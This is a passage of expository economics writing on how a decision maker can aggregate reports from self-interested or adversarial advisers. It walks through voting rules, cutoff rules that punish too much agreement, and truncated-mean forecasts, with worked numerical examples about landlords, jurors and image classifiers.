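Gerardi and colleagues' equilibrium only ensures that no adviser gains by lying alone, but they argue that small groups would also gain little. If signals are very accurate, groups smaller than half the panel have almost no chance of changing the outcome. With weaker signals, the smallest group that can profit from lying grows without limit as the panel grows. In the panel of 1,001, about 600 advisers have the right signal, so about 167 people would have to report the wrong state to overturn the majority.

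A panel of only landlords could still defeat the rule. If they all reverse their signals and claim to want what tenants want, the official nearly always identifies the wrong state and chooses what suits the landlords. Even her concessions favour them, because they have also reversed their stated wishes. No landlord would gain by being honest alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that advisers may prefer a dishonest equilibrium, and they leave open whether a modified rule could exclude it.

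When advisers share sources and their signals tend to agree, an honest adviser is more likely to match the majority and less likely to change the decision, so the adviser loses less by being honest. But a group whose members all have the same signal may gain by lying together.

The official must also keep her promise. Once the advisers have reported honestly, she knows which option is probably best for the tenants and doesn't want to make the concession. If the landlords expect her to break her word, they have no reason to be honest. A town could write the rule into law before anyone gathers evidence, or an official who makes many such decisions might keep her promises to protect her reputation.

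Like the voters in Martinelli's model, advisers have little reason to learn anything, because each report hardly affects the decision. The rule therefore suits advisers who already have the evidence, such as landlords who follow rents for their own business.

### When nobody can check anyone else's evidence

Scrutiny is useful only if advisers have evidence about the same fact. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) studies advisers who each hold a separate piece of the evidence, so one adviser's report cannot be used to check whether another's is true.

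Suppose the official must approve or reject a programme of repairs to rented homes. The programme's value is the sum of its effects on many buildings, and each landlord knows only about his own. The conflict is milder than the one over the housing tax because everyone prefers a programme with a higher total value, but landlords would still approve some programmes that the official would reject.

In the paper's small example, there are two advisers. Each building's effect is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The official gains the total of the two effects, while each landlord gains the total plus 3 and so always wants approval. If one landlord knew both effects, he would say whatever led to approval and the official would learn nothing. With two landlords, she can use this rule:

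| Reported total | Chance of this total | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/9 | 0 |
| −1 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 0 | 3/9 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

A landlord who exaggerates by one point raises the reported total by one. If the true total is −1, this turns a certain rejection into a certain approval, which is worth 2 to him. If the true total is 0, it reduces the chance of approval from 1 to 1/3. Approval is worth 3 to him in that case, so his expected loss is 2. He considers the two cases equally likely, so he gains nothing on average from exaggerating.

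The official benefits from this rule, although it often leads her to reject the best programmes. On average she gains 4/27, a third of what she would gain if she knew both effects. More complicated rules that also depend on who reported what can raise her average gain slightly, to 10/63.

### Why the best rule punishes too much agreement

Best and colleagues prove that, when there are many advisers, the optimal rule depends only on the reported total. Under this rule, the decision maker approves the programme if the total lies between two cutoffs and rejects it if the total is too low or too high. A very high total means the reports agree unusually strongly in the direction all the landlords favour.

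Suppose the official wants to approve programmes of above-average value, while the landlords want to approve any that are no more than one standard deviation below average. Solving the paper's equations for this case gives cutoffs of 0.51 standard deviations below average and 1.96 above, and the official approves only the programmes between them. She gives up the best 2.5 percent of all programmes. In return, she avoids 15 percent that the landlords want and she does not, though she still approves another 19 percent that only the landlords want.

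One landlord's exaggeration matters only if the total is near a cutoff. The total is about six times as likely to be near the lower cutoff as the upper one, but approval is worth about six times as much to him near the upper one. His possible gain and loss therefore balance.

Rejecting the highest totals does little harm because they are rare when everybody is honest. It also deters exaggeration effectively, because a slight exaggeration raises the chance of a very high total by a larger proportion than the chance of a moderate one. If the landlords have different biases, the official should give more weight to the less biased ones.

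In this example, the rule gives the official 73 percent of the value she would get from knowing every building's effect, compared with 61 percent if she let the landlords decide. Adding landlords does not close the remaining gap, because Best and colleagues assume that a larger population divides the same total evidence into smaller pieces, so each landlord knows less as his influence shrinks. The chance that landlords want the programme and the official does not stays at 34 percent.

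The result would be different if each new landlord added a new building as important as the existing ones. The possible totals would spread out, while the range of disagreement stayed the same width. With 10,000 landlords, the chance that the total fell in that range would be only about 0.4 percent. The official could let the landlords decide and lose almost nothing, even though nobody could check their reports.

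Punishing agreement can also be worthwhile when advisers have evidence about the same fact. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, consider jurors who are more eager to convict than the lawmaker who designs the voting rule. In their example, each of nine jurors has a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The jurors want to convict if at least three signals point to guilt, but the lawmaker wants to convict only if at least five do.

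The paper doesn't specify the stakes in this example. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, jurors consider a wrongful acquittal 16 times as bad as a wrongful conviction, and the lawmaker considers the two equally bad. The best rule then works as follows.

| Votes to convict | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 5 to 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 0% |

Acquitting when the vote to convict is unanimous discourages jurors with a signal of innocence from voting to convict. Kattwinkel and Winter point out that the Talmud contains a similar rule for death-penalty cases: a defendant went free if the judges unanimously found him guilty. Best and colleagues note that in Kattwinkel and Winter's model, unlike their own, the conflict between the lawmaker and the jurors fades as the number of jurors grows. A large jury's combined signals nearly always make guilt or innocence so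 clear that the lawmaker and the jurors agree.

### When some advisers may say anything

The rules so far assume that liars weigh what they would gain or lose by lying. An adviser who has taken a bribe may ignore the official's rewards. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* therefore assumes that some experts are honest and that the others may report anything. The liars know the true state, see the honest reports and work together. The official knows how many liars there are but not who they are.

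She also does not know how the honest experts' signals are related. They might be independent, or the experts might all make the same mistakes. She wants a rule that turns the reports into a forecast of the probability of H and works reasonably well in every case.

The paper measures a rule by its *regret*, which is the average error of its forecasts minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. The best rule has the smallest worst-case regret. By using regret instead of error, the official does not penalize her rule for errors that even the ideal forecaster would make.

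If there are k liars and error is measured by the distance between the forecast and the truth, the best rule is a *truncated mean*. The official discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. If every report is either h or l, the official discards k of each, or all of one kind if there are fewer than k. With ten experts and two liars, the forecast is (x − 2)/6, where x is the number of h reports, but never below 0 or above 1.

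| Reports of h | Forecast probability of H |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 8 to 10 | 100% |

Suppose, for example, that the states are equally likely and honest experts are right 90 percent of the time. In H, the eight honest experts give 7.2 reports of h on average, and the liars do the most damage by reporting l, so the average forecast is at least (7.2 − 2)/6, or 87 percent. In L, the honest experts give 0.8 reports of h on average and the liars add two, so the average forecast is at most 0.8/6, or 13 percent. The average error is therefore at most 13 percent in either state. This limit holds whether or not the honest experts' signals are independent, because the calculation uses only their averages.

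No other rule can guarantee less regret. The proof constructs a case in which the honest experts tend to be wrong together:

| State | Honest reports of h | Probability in that state | Liars' reports of h | Total the official sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 87% | 0 | 8 |
| H | 2 | 13% | 0 | 2 |
| L | 6 | 13% | 2 | 8 |
| L | 0 | 87% | 2 | 2 |

The ideal forecaster would know the state, because each honest count occurs in only one of them. The official sees a total that can be 8 or 2 in either state. Her best forecast is H after 8 and L after 2, which is wrong 13 percent of the time.

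If she needs a decision instead of a forecast, she can discard the same reports and follow one of the remaining ones at random. Her regret is then the extra probability of a wrong decision, and it has the same limit. If large errors do disproportionate harm, squared error is the better measure, and she should be more cautious. With the same ten experts, her forecasts should range from 13 to 87 percent instead of 0 to 100.

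### Why the fraction of liars matters

If honest experts are right with probability p in either state and a fraction γ of all experts are liars, the worst-case regret of the truncated mean is

(1 − γ)(1 − p) / (1 − 2γ).

The number of experts does not appear in this formula. With p = 0.9, the regret is as follows.

| Share of liars | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 13% |
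| 30% | 18% |
| 40% | 30% |

Two liars among ten experts therefore do as much harm as 200 among 1,000. Multiplying every count in the worst case by 100 leaves the official with the same problem, because the additional honest experts make the same mistakes as the others. If the honest signals were independent, 1,000 experts would be far more useful than ten. At least about 720 would report h in H, and at most about 280 would do so in L, so the official would almost never choose wrongly.

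The formula applies only up to a limit, which is 44 percent liars in this example. At that point the regret reaches 50 percent, and the official does just as well by ignoring the experts. A moderate error about the number of liars is less serious. If two of the ten experts are liars, a similar calculation gives a regret of 13 percent when she discards two reports from each end, 16 percent when she discards three, and 22.5 percent when she discards one. A simple average of all ten reports has a regret of 28 percent.

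The result also depends on honest experts being equally accurate. Suppose instead that their accuracy can differ and that they report probabilities rather than h or l. One honest expert might know the state while all the others know nothing and report 50 percent. A single liar can then claim to be certain of the opposite state. In either state, the official sees one expert who is certain of H, one who is certain of L and the rest at 50 percent, so she can only guess, however many uninformed honest experts are added.

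The paper tests its rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 images from a set of 50,000. The classifiers decided whether a picture belonged to a particular category, such as cats, and were right about 85 percent of the time on average. The researchers then added liars that either answered at random or always gave the opposite of the answer most honest classifiers gave.

The paper's rule had lower squared error than a simple average when many liars contradicted the majority. The average did slightly better with only a few random liars, because the rule is designed for worse cases. Truncation, which discards some reports and follows a random one of the rest, was right about 96 percent of the time, as was an ordinary majority vote. The classifiers were accurate enough that their majority was usually right despite the liars, so this test gives little reason to prefer truncation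 to voting. The main advantage of truncation is that it has a guarantee for cases in which honest experts make the same mistakes.

### What a larger panel adds

The three main models differ on whether a larger panel helps because their assumptions differ about what each new adviser knows and why advisers lie.

| Model | What a new adviser brings | Who may lie | Loss in a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
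| Gerardi and colleagues | Independent evidence about the same fact | Anyone who gains by it, acting alone | Approaches zero |
| Best and colleagues | A smaller piece of a fixed total | Anyone who gains by it, acting alone | Stays above zero |
| *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* | Possibly the same mistakes as the others | A fixed share, acting together | Depends on the share of liars |

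A large panel can be reliable even when its members are self-interested. The landlords in Gerardi and colleagues' model may all want the opposite of what the official wants, yet she can learn the state while giving up almost nothing. The advisers in Best and colleagues' model have a milder conflict with the decision maker, but she never gets the full benefit of their evidence.

Even when liars ignore incentives, the official can become almost certain of the state as the panel grows, provided the honest experts' signals are independent and the share of liars stays below a limit. If signals are right 90 percent of the time, that limit is about 44 percent, by the same condition that made a poll safe for the tenants. If the honest experts may make the same mistakes, the limit is unchanged, but a larger panel no longer reduces her regret.

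An official who misjudges what her advisers' evidence is about may choose a harmful rule. If landlords all have independent evidence about the same rents, near-unanimity in a large panel is a good sign, and rejecting it would waste their evidence. If each landlord reports only on his own building, agreeing with the others is not evidence of honesty, and rewarding agreement would encourage landlords to report whatever they expect the others to say.
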